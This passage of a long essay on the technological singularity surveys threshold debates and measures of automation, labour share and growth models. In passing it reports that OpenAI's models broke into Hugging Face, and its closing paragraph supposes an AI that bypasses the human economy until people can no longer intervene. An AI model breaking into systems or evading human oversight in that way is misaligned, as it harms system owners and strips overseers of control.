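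However, the indicators differ in how directly they feed back into their own growth. Faster rockets do little to help people design even faster ones, whereas better AI can do AI research. Population growth also had this feedback, since more people could produce more food and inventions, but it weakened when people in richer societies chose to have fewer children. Chislenko's history therefore shows that real feedback can stop, but it gives no reason to treat AI as just another fashion.

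He also proposed replacing "singularity" with "Concept Horizon", meaning the limit of what a particular observer can understand, so each observer would have their own horizon. He thought most people had already reached theirs, because they had long ago lost track of how civilisation was developing. Research organisations with better models might keep up for much longer.

These horizons could still fall close together if change were fast enough. Suppose experts can follow change at eight times the pace that other people can. If the pace doubles every ten years, the experts lose track 30 years after everybody else. If it doubles every month, they lose track only three months later. Nearly everyone would then reach the limit at about the same time, but this would be a result of the transition and could not have started it.

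Chislenko expected many thresholds, but no single one that mattered more than all the rest. He wrote that certain problems need some minimum amount of a resource, and that they are solved once people have that amount.

### A surge through a slow world

The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not yet used it to make themselves much smarter.

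His other argument applies even if superintelligence arrives suddenly. A superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of people and companies, so it would have to work mostly at their pace. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. Narayanan and Kapoor now make much the same argument about the spread of AI.

Slow effects can still have a sudden cause. Suppose a superintelligence designs a much better battery in one afternoon. Building the factories takes three years, redesigning cars takes two more, and replacing the old cars takes another fifteen. Drivers would see a gradual change over twenty years, but its cause could be dated to that afternoon. More's argument therefore counts against what Bostrom called verticality, meaning extremely fast development, but not against a threshold event. Slow effects would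 make the event harder to recognise, because confirming it from its consequences would take years.

More also assumed that there would be few superintelligences, or that they would spread through ordinary economic channels. He allowed that physical change could come faster if advanced robotics or nanotechnology already existed. Work done entirely on computers avoids many of the delays he described. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone's cooperation.

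### People fill the gaps

In a late 2021 conversation that they later made public, AI researcher Richard Ngo gave Eliezer Yudkowsky a general reason to expect few thresholds in AI's impact: people will do whatever AI cannot yet do.

Suppose a project has ten steps, and people do the ones machines cannot. A machine that can do only one step is already useful, and each further ability saves a little more labour. If machines had to complete the project alone, they would produce nothing until they could do all ten steps.

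Ngo was once persuaded by a comparison with evolution. Humans became vastly more capable in a very short time by biological standards, so AI might do the same. He found this less convincing after looking into the details, because he thought the human leap came partly from a sharp cultural shift that AI training would not repeat. Culture lets people build on what others have learned instead of starting again. In his view, it made such an abrupt difference because our ancestors had no existing culture to learn from. If another intelligent species had already had one, humans could have learned from it, as AI can learn from ours, and would have developed more gradually.

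Yudkowsky replied that complicated systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth trends, and that people imagine a single smooth trend only when they do not know the details. Human history had a threshold somewhere around communication or culture. He took this to mean that the history of AI would have strange thresholds of its own, even if nobody could say what they were.

He also pointed out that developers can run an AI at ever larger scale, whereas human brains cannot be enlarged or joined together. Ngo answered that trained neural networks could not easily be made to use extra computing power while running. That objection has weakened since 2021, because newer models can use more computing power on harder questions.

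Yudkowsky's best reply was to accept Ngo's argument for some kinds of work and reject it for others. He agreed that people would build products that were mostly human work plus one thing done by AI. But he argued that this combination would not help with entirely new things that require many abilities people lack. If a design needs two kinds of reasoning that are both beyond any human, an AI cannot produce it until it has mastered both, because no human can supply the missing one.

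The evidence so far supports Ngo on work that people can already do. Anthropic rated about three-quarters of its research and development as still needing more than high-level human supervision in August 2026. Yudkowsky's exception is harder to test because nobody knows which achievements would need several superhuman abilities at once.

### From chimpanzees to people

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares restated the evolutionary argument in 2025 on the If Anyone Builds It website. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* observes that human and chimpanzee brains have largely the same parts. Humans have no special module for engineering. The wiring differs somewhat, but the main difference in gross anatomy is that human brains are three or four times larger. Yet only humans have been to the moon. If a modest change in the brain could make so much difference, a modest change in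 an AI might too.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI can grow by a factor of three or four very quickly. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. An unofficial estimate gives GPT-4, released four years later, about 1.8 trillion. That 1,200-fold increase is equivalent to growing by a factor of 3.5 every eight or nine months. But it also counts against a simple version of the comparison with brains. Models grew by a larger factor than the one separating a chimpanzee's brain from a person's at least five times in succession. They improved a great deal, but no single step produced a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people.

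The comparison is also a poor guide to how suddenly such a difference arises. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that our ancestors' brains improved in small steps. The gap looks abrupt today partly because the species in between, such as *Homo erectus*, are extinct. The comparison is good evidence that small biological changes can add up to an enormous difference in ability, but not that the difference arrived on a particular day or even in a particular century.

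Those who expect continuous progress, such as the AI researcher Paul Christiano, also object that the ability to do science was a by-product of evolution's selection for survival and reproduction. AI companies, by contrast, aim directly at useful abilities and test for them constantly, so they are likely to find and sell a weak version of an ability before they have a strong one.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. This is close to Ngo's point about culture. They suggest that the missing piece might instead be long-term memory, continual learning or the ability to build better AI, but admit they do not know. If Anyone Builds It also says that its warning about superintelligence does not depend on a threshold, and that the possibility of one only makes it more urgent to act early.

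Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which lies mainly in how the brain's cortex learns, and that large language models lack it. His evidence includes how little evolution separates chimpanzees from people. People with the same brain design later invented farming, computers and rockets, although none of these was obviously connected to life on the savannah.

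Byrnes expects researchers to need at most about 30 person-years of further work to get from the first system with this core that does anything impressive to superintelligence. That might take up to two years, or almost no time if a single training run passed both points in the same week.

Ngo's gap-filling would not smooth this transition, because language models can already do so much that an early version of the new system would have nothing to add. Few people would use it until it was nearly complete. Byrnes also disputes some of More's physical delays. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, and an AI that learned as well as people do could learn to use existing machines just as quickly.

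Critics answered that a weak version would come first and that developers could combine it with language models, which would spread out the gains. Go programs took years to pass through the range of human ability. Evolution works by small steps, so each part of the brain's method must have been useful when it appeared. But a defender of Byrnes's view pointed out that copying differs from inventing. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working machines, but someone copying a modern engine part by part might have nothing that ran until the last part was in place.

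Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools, like search engines, and never become independent researchers. Anthropic's figures for 2026, if they are roughly right, are evidence against that expectation. His separate claim that a much better learning method exists could still be true. If such a method does exist, nobody can use the smooth progress of language models to predict when someone will find it.

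### Blurred boundaries

Some people infer that there is no threshold because there is no exact boundary. This assumes that a threshold would require us to identify the minute that separated the old world from the new. Philosophers illustrate this kind of problem with baldness. If a man with 100,000 hairs loses them one at a time, he is not bald at first and is bald at the end, but no single hair seems to make the difference.

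Baldness is real but has borderline cases, in which two people can know all the facts about a man's hair and still disagree about whether he is bald. The argument over whether the singularity had begun by 2026 may be partly of this kind. If so, more evidence about AI would not settle it.

The vagueness of the term "singularity" also leaves open how fast the change would happen. A man can go bald over twenty years or in five minutes at the barber's. The word "bald" is equally vague in both cases, but only the visit to the barber is an event with a clear date. Similarly, a sudden transition to a singularity could still have a recognisable date, even if its exact starting point were unclear, as long as one week was clearly before it and the next was clearly after.

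A gradual cause does not always have a gradual effect. If Anyone Builds It illustrates this with a nuclear chain reaction, like the one in Fermi's pile. Showing that no threshold exists therefore requires showing that both a trend and its effects are smooth.

In many countries, people legally become adults at 18. That date is exact and easy to recognise, but reaching it does not make a person mature. Governments could choose a similar line for AI, such as a measured rate of progress at which they would consider slowing development. They could then act on that line even without a natural threshold, though they would have to agree on it in advance.

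### A threshold that nobody recognises

Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, think that an exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but that nobody can know what it is. Whether or not they are right about baldness, a threshold could exist without anyone being able to recognise it. Kelly argued that the singularity is a phantom, but he also wrote that a real change to a new level of organisation was coming and that people would be unable to see it from within. He illustrated this with a caveman who fails to persuade his friends that they have begun to talk.

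Yudkowsky is a clearer example, because he expects thresholds but doubts that people will get a warning they agree on. In 2017 he argued that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. He started from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley filled a room with smoke while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students who each sat with two actors pretending not to care. Of eight groups of three real students, five failed to report the smoke even when it made them cough.

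Yudkowsky thinks the students stayed because they were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it, and everyone knows the others have heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He predicted that no sign of approaching AGI, short of a running AGI, would let people react without embarrassment, because each sign would be open to dispute.

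He gave several examples of how little experts can see in advance. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he supervised one in Chicago. AI researchers in one survey also gave very different dates for similar questions. Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance within 44 years. For those asked about every occupation instead, the figure was 121 years. The second group had first been asked about individual occupations, which may have pushed their final answer later.

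At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One predicted that programs, which then scored 50 to 60% on a test of common-sense language understanding, would not reach 80 or 90% in that time. Within months a new program scored about 70%, closer to the predicted limit but still below it.

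Yudkowsky also listed the signs that sceptical researchers said would convince them. They wanted to see how to build AGI with existing tools, to stop finding their own work difficult, or to be impressed by how intelligent an AI seemed in conversation. The first two would come very late, if at all. Companies pay researchers to work on difficult problems, so frontier work always feels hard. Chatbots have since impressed many people with how intelligent they seem, but this has not produced agreement.

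Grace, whose work on abrupt progress appears above, replied in 2021 that the fire alarm was a misleading model. She argued that people can start acting gradually, as evidence grows and more of them speak out, without a single event that gives everyone permission at once. The smoke experiment also has another possible explanation, since a student may take other people's calm as evidence that there is no danger. If so, better information would help even if nobody felt less embarrassed.

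The events of 2026 give both Grace and Yudkowsky some support. In July, AI researchers appealed to governments even though no single alarm had settled the matter, which is the kind of gradual shift Grace described. But the dispute over whether the singularity had begun showed that the signs were still as open to disagreement as Yudkowsky had predicted. His argument concerns warnings before AGI exists. A running AGI might be easy to recognise, but by then it would be too late for the preparations a warning is meant to allow.

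## How would a rising share of automated work mark the transition?

Even without a signal that everyone accepts, people could follow the transition by measuring how much of the world's work machines do. On this view, a singularity would be the period in which most work passed from people to machines. It would have no starting day, so the share of automated work would be a marker of the transition rather than a threshold event.

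The parts of this view come from several writers, and no single author has set it out as a whole. The writers disagree about how fast the share of automated work will rise and how the rise will end.

### Where the view comes from

The idea of watching the job market for signs of the singularity goes back at least to 1993, when Vinge listed the symptoms he expected to see beforehand. One was that machines would replace "higher- and higher-level jobs" until predictions of technological unemployment (lasting joblessness caused by machines) finally came true. He thought that tools such as computer-aided design had already removed most low-level drudgery, leaving the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite. He accepted rising automation as a marker, but he still expected a sudden event to follow, so he did not accept that the singularity would have no beginning.

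Hanson argued that the share of automated work would rise slowly and steadily. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, Hanson (2015) observed that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while machines displaced workers at a fairly constant rate. *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs* reproduces a post in which he explains this pattern by arguing that jobs differ enormously in how good a machine must be to take them over.

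Suppose, for illustration, that the requirements for different jobs range evenly over 20 factors of ten, and that machines become ten times as capable every five years. Machines would then take over 5% of the original jobs every five years, or 1% a year, for a century, even though their abilities grow exponentially. The rate would not stay steady if many jobs had similar requirements. If half of all jobs fell within a single factor of ten, for example, machines would take over that half in five years. Martin Ford, whose book Hanson was reviewing, feared such a clump, but Hanson saw no particular reason to expect one.

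Hanson's evidence for a steady rate was thin, and in the same review he wished somebody would compile a record of past displacement. *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) later used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. The average level of automation did not change significantly, and changes in a job's automation did not predict changes in its pay or employment. But the experts' standards may have shifted, so that a job that seemed highly automated in 1999 might have seemed only moderately automated in 2019. Hanson concedes in *Automation* that in that case automation could have increased greatly without appearing in the data.

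The main change Scholl and Hanson found was that jobs had become more suitable for automation. In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, his post on the published version, Hanson suggests that this happened because machines had taken over neighbouring tasks. If so, each automated task makes the next one a little easier to automate, and the linear trend could eventually accelerate. The data end before the present generation of AI, so they are weak evidence about it.

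Econlib (2011) quotes Hanson saying that machines would continue to "slowly chip away" at human jobs, and objects that the bottom of a long S-curve can look like a straight line. Hanson replied in a comment that he expected a speed-up and a big, sudden effect within a century, but that it was not close.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" makes the most detailed case that the use of AI will rise slowly. They argue that firms and laws adapt slowly and that development is slow too. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, explains that developers need lessons from real use before they can improve a method further. AlphaZero, a chess program, became better than any human after three hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because their developers had to learn from real roads.

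Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan sums up the future of labour as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." But in *What will be left for us to work on?* he allows that AI agents might take all our jobs, though he does not think rising benchmark scores show that they soon will.

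The writer Calum Chace coined the term "Economic Singularity" for the moment when the vast majority of people no longer have jobs. Chace (2025) expects this to happen suddenly, not through a gradual rise in unemployment as machines take over one profession after another. Automation makes goods cheaper, so people buy more and firms need more workers for whatever machines cannot yet do. As long as some paid jobs remain that only people can do, he expects almost everyone to have one, although they will have to change jobs more and more often. When machines can do the last of these jobs, he expects an "avalanche" from full employment to full unemployment. He considers 2040 a reasonable guess for when this will happen.

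Chace and the gradualists could therefore agree on how many tasks machines do in a given year and still disagree about when people will lose their jobs. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, similarly divides the debate about AI and jobs into the questions of when AI will reliably complete many work tasks and how strongly the economy will create new jobs.

### Four measures

The phrase "automation share" can refer to at least four things:

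- the share of tasks that machines could do
- the share of tasks that people actually give them
- the share of workers whom machines have displaced
- the share of income that goes to machines' owners instead of to workers, which economists usually track through labour's share of income

A hypothetical country has 1,000 workers who earn $60,000 each, or $60 million out of a total income of $100 million. AI then becomes able to do 60% of their tasks, weighted by working time. Firms automate only a third of those tasks, because the rest would require new software, new rules or more trusting customers. This frees the equivalent of 200 workers, of whom 170 find other work and 30 do not. Total income rises to $115 million, and the 970 people still in work earn $63,000 each, or about $61 million altogether.

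| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks machines could do | 60% |
| Tasks people give them | 20% |
| Workers displaced | 3% |
| Labour's share of income | down from 60% to 53% |

Whether the singularity has begun in this country depends on whether the threshold is machines being able to do half of all tasks or half of workers losing their jobs. Machines can already do half of all tasks, but few workers have lost their jobs. Labour's share of income has fallen by seven percentage points, even though people in work earn 5% more.

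The measures can also change independently. If a recession puts another 50 people out of work, the share of the original workers without a job rises to 8%, but machines do no more work than before.

Gaps between when work can be automated and when the job disappears have been normal. Inventors had automated telephone switching by the early 1890s, but AT&T kept hiring manual operators for about another thirty years, and the job did not disappear until around 1980. Freund and Mann say the historical record suggests that automation changes the tasks within a job long before it eliminates the job. Weavers, for example, continued to work during the Industrial Revolution.

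### A share of what?

The automated share of work depends on the total, which changes when people take up new tasks. Suppose people do 100 tasks. Each decade, machines take over half of the tasks people are doing, both old and new, and people then take up 50 more. People therefore end each decade with 100 tasks, and everyone can stay employed. The table shows the share of tasks that machines do under three different totals.

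| Decades | Of the original 100 tasks | Of all tasks, including new ones | Of a list that drops tasks once machines do them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 88% | 60% | 0% |

Machines reach 50% after ten years, after twenty years or never, depending on the list.

The last column exaggerates a real problem, which is that researchers who used only a newer list of job tasks would miss every task that had already disappeared. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) describes a method for comparing older and newer official lists of the tasks in American jobs. A language model classifies an old task as "declined" if nothing similar appears on the newer list and if automation, obsolescence or a similar cause plausibly explains why.

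The share of work that counts as automated also depends on the starting date. *Will Automation Lead To Economic Crisis?* (2019) calculates that, by one way of counting, the countries it considers already have 49 "robots" worth of automation for each person, although employment is about as high as it has always been. By that count, machines there would be doing 49/50, or 98%, of the work and would have passed the 50% mark long ago.

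Economic growth creates another difficulty, because machines change the price and quantity of what they produce. Suppose two services cost $50 each when people provide them, and a machine then provides one of them for $5. The machine does half of the tasks but accounts for only $5 of the $55 that customers spend, or 9%. If the low price leads customers to buy ten times as much of the automated service, the machine's share of spending rises to 50%. Its share of the work, valued at the prices people charged, rises to 91%. But customers would never have bought most of that work at the old price, so the 91% figure overstates how much work people lost to the machine.

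Narayanan and Kapoor call humans "a moving target" in *AGI is not a milestone*. Automated tasks become cheaper and so make up less of the value of all work, while people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do. A machine that outperformed people at most of today's valuable work might therefore outperform them at a much smaller share of the work valued ten years later.

### What machines could do

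In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson complained in his review of Ford that this figure came mainly from their own judgement of 70 kinds of job, 30 of which they labelled automatable and 40 not automatable.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark is a more careful attempt. Hundreds of experts helped build it from realistic tasks across many American occupations. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on the benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. If GDPval measured the share of work that machines could do, that share would have been very high by February 2026, yet AI's effects on the economy remained small.

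The article's explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks they can set and score quickly, again and again, so they choose tidy ones with clear endings. To see what this leaves out, its author gave AI agents three tasks from the institute's own work:

- The agent had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The result looked good, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the real model's.
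- It had to write an article from data the author supplied. After two rounds of feedback, with about 40 comments in all, there were still so many small errors that the author preferred to start again.
- It had to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. One agent managed the main text on one site but made up the footnotes.

The author estimated a 50% chance that AI could rebuild the website by late 2027, copy an article by mid-2028 and write one by late 2028 or early 2029. One person ran these short trials, and companies have since replaced the models, so the particular failures may already be out of date. The trials are still good evidence that a model can match experts on GDPval and be unable to do an ordinary office job.

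The trials also complicate Vinge's symptom. He expected machines to move from lower-level to higher-level work, but the agents did very badly at the copying, which was the dullest of the three tasks. AI can therefore take over some high-level jobs before it has taken over all the low-level ones, so the level of the latest job automated is a poor guide to how much work remains.

Nobody can list all the remaining tasks in advance, because people may not notice that a task is necessary until a machine has done the rest of the work. For example, Epoch AI staff prepare questions before recording a podcast, and AI might soon do this better than they can. The difficult part would then be asking good follow-up questions during the conversation.

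### What people give machines to do

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey provides some of the best regular data on AI use. It represents all American businesses with employees, except farms, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026). Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the Bureau contacts 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million, so it contacts each one every twelve weeks.

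Until the autumn of 2025, the Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services. By September of that year, between 7% and 13% said they did, depending on the size of the firm. In November the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function. Willison's chart, which averages six surveys and runs to the release of 22 October 2026, gives these figures for the larger firms:

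| Employees | Firms using AI in any business function |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |

Reported AI use among the largest firms roughly tripled in about a year, from 13% to 40.7%, but the survey question changed between the two figures. A firm that used AI only in its accounts department might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Use has risen steadily under the new wording, so the increase is partly real, but nobody can say exactly how much of the gap that growth explains.

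A firm also counts as a user whether it gives AI one task or a thousand. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of a Census research paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026. Weighting the firms by employment raises the figure to 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. The weighted figure counts all the employees of a firm that uses AI, even if only one department does, so it is not the share of employees who used AI. About two-thirds of adopters said they mainly used AI to augment workers' tasks.

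Other surveys produce very different numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is less than 4% of a 40-hour week. One could therefore put the spread of AI in early 2026 at 69%, 32%, 18% or 4%. The surveys cover different countries and firms, but their questions are so different that the figures would vary even if the samples were identical.

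The share of working hours spent using AI is a closer measure of automated work than the share of firms using it, although an hour of using AI is not an hour of automated work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours. Use has certainly grown in the two years since, but the distinction between using AI and automating work still matters.

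AI companies can see which tasks people give their models. Epoch AI cites the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks what people use Anthropic's models for, as one source showing that use varies greatly between occupations. However, such records cover only the work that people bring to one company's AI. A third of those requests could concern programming without AI doing a third of the world's programming.

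The Census survey, by contrast, covers most of the economy but leaves out businesses without employees, so it misses the boom in one-person firms that Kahn described. Someone who runs a company alone with a dozen AI agents would not appear in the survey, even though they may be one of the clearest examples of automation.

### Who loses work

So far few firms report AI-related job cuts; The Culled Criterion puts the share at 2%. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

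Small firms appear to show a similar pattern. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,473 people who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses. Among those using AI, 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added some. People who take such courses may not be typical business owners.

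But a firm can need fewer workers without dismissing anyone. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found that 26% of small businesses had skipped a full-time hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid somebody off in response to AI. Skipping a hire was about four times as common as laying off a worker. An owner who leaves a vacancy unfilled can truthfully tell Goldman Sachs that the workforce has not changed. Layoff counts also omit the person who would have been hired, who is often looking for a first job.

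Official unemployment figures can miss people too, because they count only those who are looking for work. *Technological Unemployment* (2018) recommends watching the labour-force participation rate instead, which falls when people give up looking. But a change in one group can offset a change in another. Between 1950 and 2000, American women entered the workforce while men left it at almost the same rate, so the total rose only moderately. If AI pushed one group out of the workforce, a similar rise in another group's participation could hide the loss.

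Even a perfect count of displaced workers might give very little warning of the transition. *Technological unemployment AI vs. most important century AI* argues that AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful and versatile to cause lasting mass unemployment, because it would have to outcompete people at both their existing jobs and most of the jobs they might move to. An AI that transformed the world through research would not need to be good at cleaning hotels or fitting pipes, so it could arrive soon after the kind that causes mass unemployment, or even before it. If it came first, unemployment would still be low when the most important part of the transition began.

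### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income shows how much of the gain from automation reaches workers, which employment figures do not measure. Hanson bet $1,200 at odds of 12 to 1 that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of this share would not fall below 40% by 2025, and it stayed well above that level.

A fall in labour's share of income would not prove that machines had caused it. Hanson notes in his review that the American share had been falling since about 2000, and that economists had reasonable explanations besides automation, including changes in demographics, regulation and the way firms organise work. In the imaginary country above, labour's share would also fall if rents rose and wages did not.

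Still, the share could reveal a collapse in the value of human work that employment figures would hide. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* argues that everyone could have a job even if AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. For example, an AI system might be able to write 100 reports or teach 10 lessons in an hour, while a person could write one report or teach one lesson. The AI could write 10 reports in the time it takes to teach a lesson, but a person could write only one. If there aren't enough AI systems to do everything, it makes sense for them to write the reports and for people to teach.

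Under this argument, people would have work but not necessarily good pay. If an hour of the AI system's time costs $500, a lesson from it costs $50, so a person can charge up to $50 for a lesson of the same quality. If the AI system's time costs $5 an hour, a person can charge only 50 cents. Everyone could be employed in both cases, but in the second they could not live on their earnings. Many would stop working, and some would appear in the statistics as having left the labour force by choice.

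In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) describe such a future, in which human expertise loses its economic value because machines are more capable and cheaper. They think the central problem would be keeping democracy stable without a labour market that gives most adults substantial earning power. This would be a singularity in von Neumann's sense, because human affairs could hardly continue in their familiar form, and it could happen without any mass layoffs.

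### Is there anything special about half?

On most of the measures, there is no reason to expect a change at a share of 50%, although the number is easy to remember. Nothing comparable to Fermi's pile reaching criticality happens between 49% and 51% of tasks. The date of the crossing also shifts by decades depending on which tasks are counted.

A particular level of automation can matter if something else depends on it. The critical share in AI research is an example, but it varies with r and covers only research tasks. Machines could pass it in a few laboratories while doing a much smaller share of the work in the whole economy.

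A better argument for setting the threshold at half is political, because majorities win votes. Roughly 60% of American adults have a job. If about one worker in six lost theirs and did not find another, most adults would live on something other than their own pay, and they might vote for very different taxes and benefits. But retired people and students already belong to that group, so an ageing country could reach that majority without any automation.

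A set level of automation can still be a useful convention. To use one, governments would have to fix the list of tasks, the weights and the wording of the questions in advance, and keep the old series going whenever they introduced a new one. The Census Bureau's change of question shows how easily a series can break. Epoch AI suggests asking people in many occupations to choose real tasks from their jobs and regularly test AI on them. A fixed set of such tasks would give comparable results from year to year, but it would gradually become outdated as people's work changed.

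A fixed list of tasks would not show who is in charge, however. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, machines may eventually do nearly all the tasks while people keep their jobs as supervisors. A supervisor who approves 20 of an AI's decisions in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each one and can probably understand them. One who approves 500 has less than a minute for each and may do little more than press a button. Both would appear in employment statistics as people controlling machines.

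## Could a gradual rise in automation still end in a sudden break?

A steady rise in the share of automated work need not have steady effects. The tasks left to people can limit a whole economy, as well as AI research. As fewer of these tasks remain, automating one more can have a much larger effect than it did at the start.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, builds a model on this idea, in which machines do a share f of all tasks and people do the rest. The most important number in the model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Above 1, the economy can largely do without a scarce task. Below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited amounts of some tasks still give only limited output. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like a car's one engine and four wheels, where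 extra wheels can't make up for a missing engine.

### The arithmetic of the last tasks

The case of zero elasticity is simple enough to work by hand. Let L be the number of workers and K the amount of work that machines can do, measured in workers. If the machines spread evenly over their tasks and the people over theirs, output is the smaller of

K/f and L/(1−f)

With unlimited machines, only the second expression matters, and output per worker is 1/(1−f). When machines do half the tasks, everybody can work on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people and output doubles. Output per worker is 10 times its original level when machines do 90% of tasks and 100 times when they do 99%.

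If f rises by one percentage point a year, output grows by about 2% in the year f goes from 50% to 51%, 11% from 90% to 91%, and 100% from 98% to 99%. Machines take over the same number of tasks each year, but those tasks make up a fiftieth of the remaining human work when f is 50% and half of it when f is 98%. Starting from 50%, output follows exactly the hyperbolic curve with a = 0.02 and b = 1, which becomes infinite in year 50. Here, though, the acceleration comes only from the shrinking amount of human work, without any feedback.

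An elasticity of zero is also a cautious assumption. With unlimited machines and an elasticity of 0.5, output per worker would be the square of these figures, or 10,000 times its original level at 99% automation.

Aghion and colleagues also describe a path towards full automation without acceleration. Each year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do, so the automated share approaches 100% without reaching it. The table compares the two paths under zero elasticity and unlimited machines.

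| Year | Share, rising one point a year | Growth over the next year | Share, if machines take 2% of the remaining tasks a year | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 60% | 2.6% | 59% | 2.0% |
| 25 | 75% | 4.2% | 70% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 90% | 11% | 78% | 2.0% |
| 48 | 98% | 100% | 81% | 2.0% |

After ten years the two shares differ by only one percentage point. No existing survey of automation is accurate enough to detect that difference, even though one path leads to a break and the other keeps growing at 2% indefinitely.

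Automation seems to have risen gradually so far, without a sudden break. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in the American economy in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The rise has slowed in percentage points, but machines have taken over a fairly constant 1.6% to 1.9% of the remaining tasks each year. If that continued, their share would reach about 88% in 2050, still without a sudden break. The estimates are shaky because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a method they call "heroic". AI could also change the pattern, since the past rate reflects machines that mostly could not do mental work.

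### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano proposed distinguishing a slow takeoff from a fast one by world output alone. Under his definition, as quoted by AI Impacts, takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

The steady rise of one point a year passes this test. Output doubles over the four years in which the share goes from 92% to 96%, and it first doubles within a single year when the share goes from 98% to 99%. A faster rise also passes if it is steady. At five points a year, output doubles over the four years in which the share goes from 60% to 80%, and it first doubles within a single year when the share goes from 90% to 95%.

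A sudden jump in automation at the end would fail the test. If the share of tasks automated rose by one point a year to 80% and then jumped to 95% within a year, output would quadruple in that year, after growing by only 20% over the previous four years. The result of the test therefore depends on whether the last tasks are automated one after another or all together.

AI Impacts dates the historical precedents for a fast takeoff in this sense to between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, but the output figures for that period are too rough for the precedents to be strong evidence. Even passing the test is only moderately reassuring. In the steady example, the one-year doubling starts just two years after the four-year doubling ends, and governments would have to use those two years well.

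AI could also develop slowly and still seem to take off suddenly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part grows faster, but it starts so small that it hardly affects the total until it is close to overtaking the rest. A commenter on the post worked out when this happens if AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output.

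If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a single year as AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the four years before that, AI output rises from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which nearly doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest. The economy therefore just completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people, and AI has added only about 12% to total output in the previous four years.

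Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that AI may have little effect on GDP until it can bypass the human economy. This is plausible because much of what people buy, such as housing and medical care, depends on permits, licences and trials, which a more intelligent designer would not speed up. An AI that could build and run its own factories would not need human customers or official approval. Growth might look ordinary until such an AI existed, and people might have lost the chance to intervene by the time growth accelerated.

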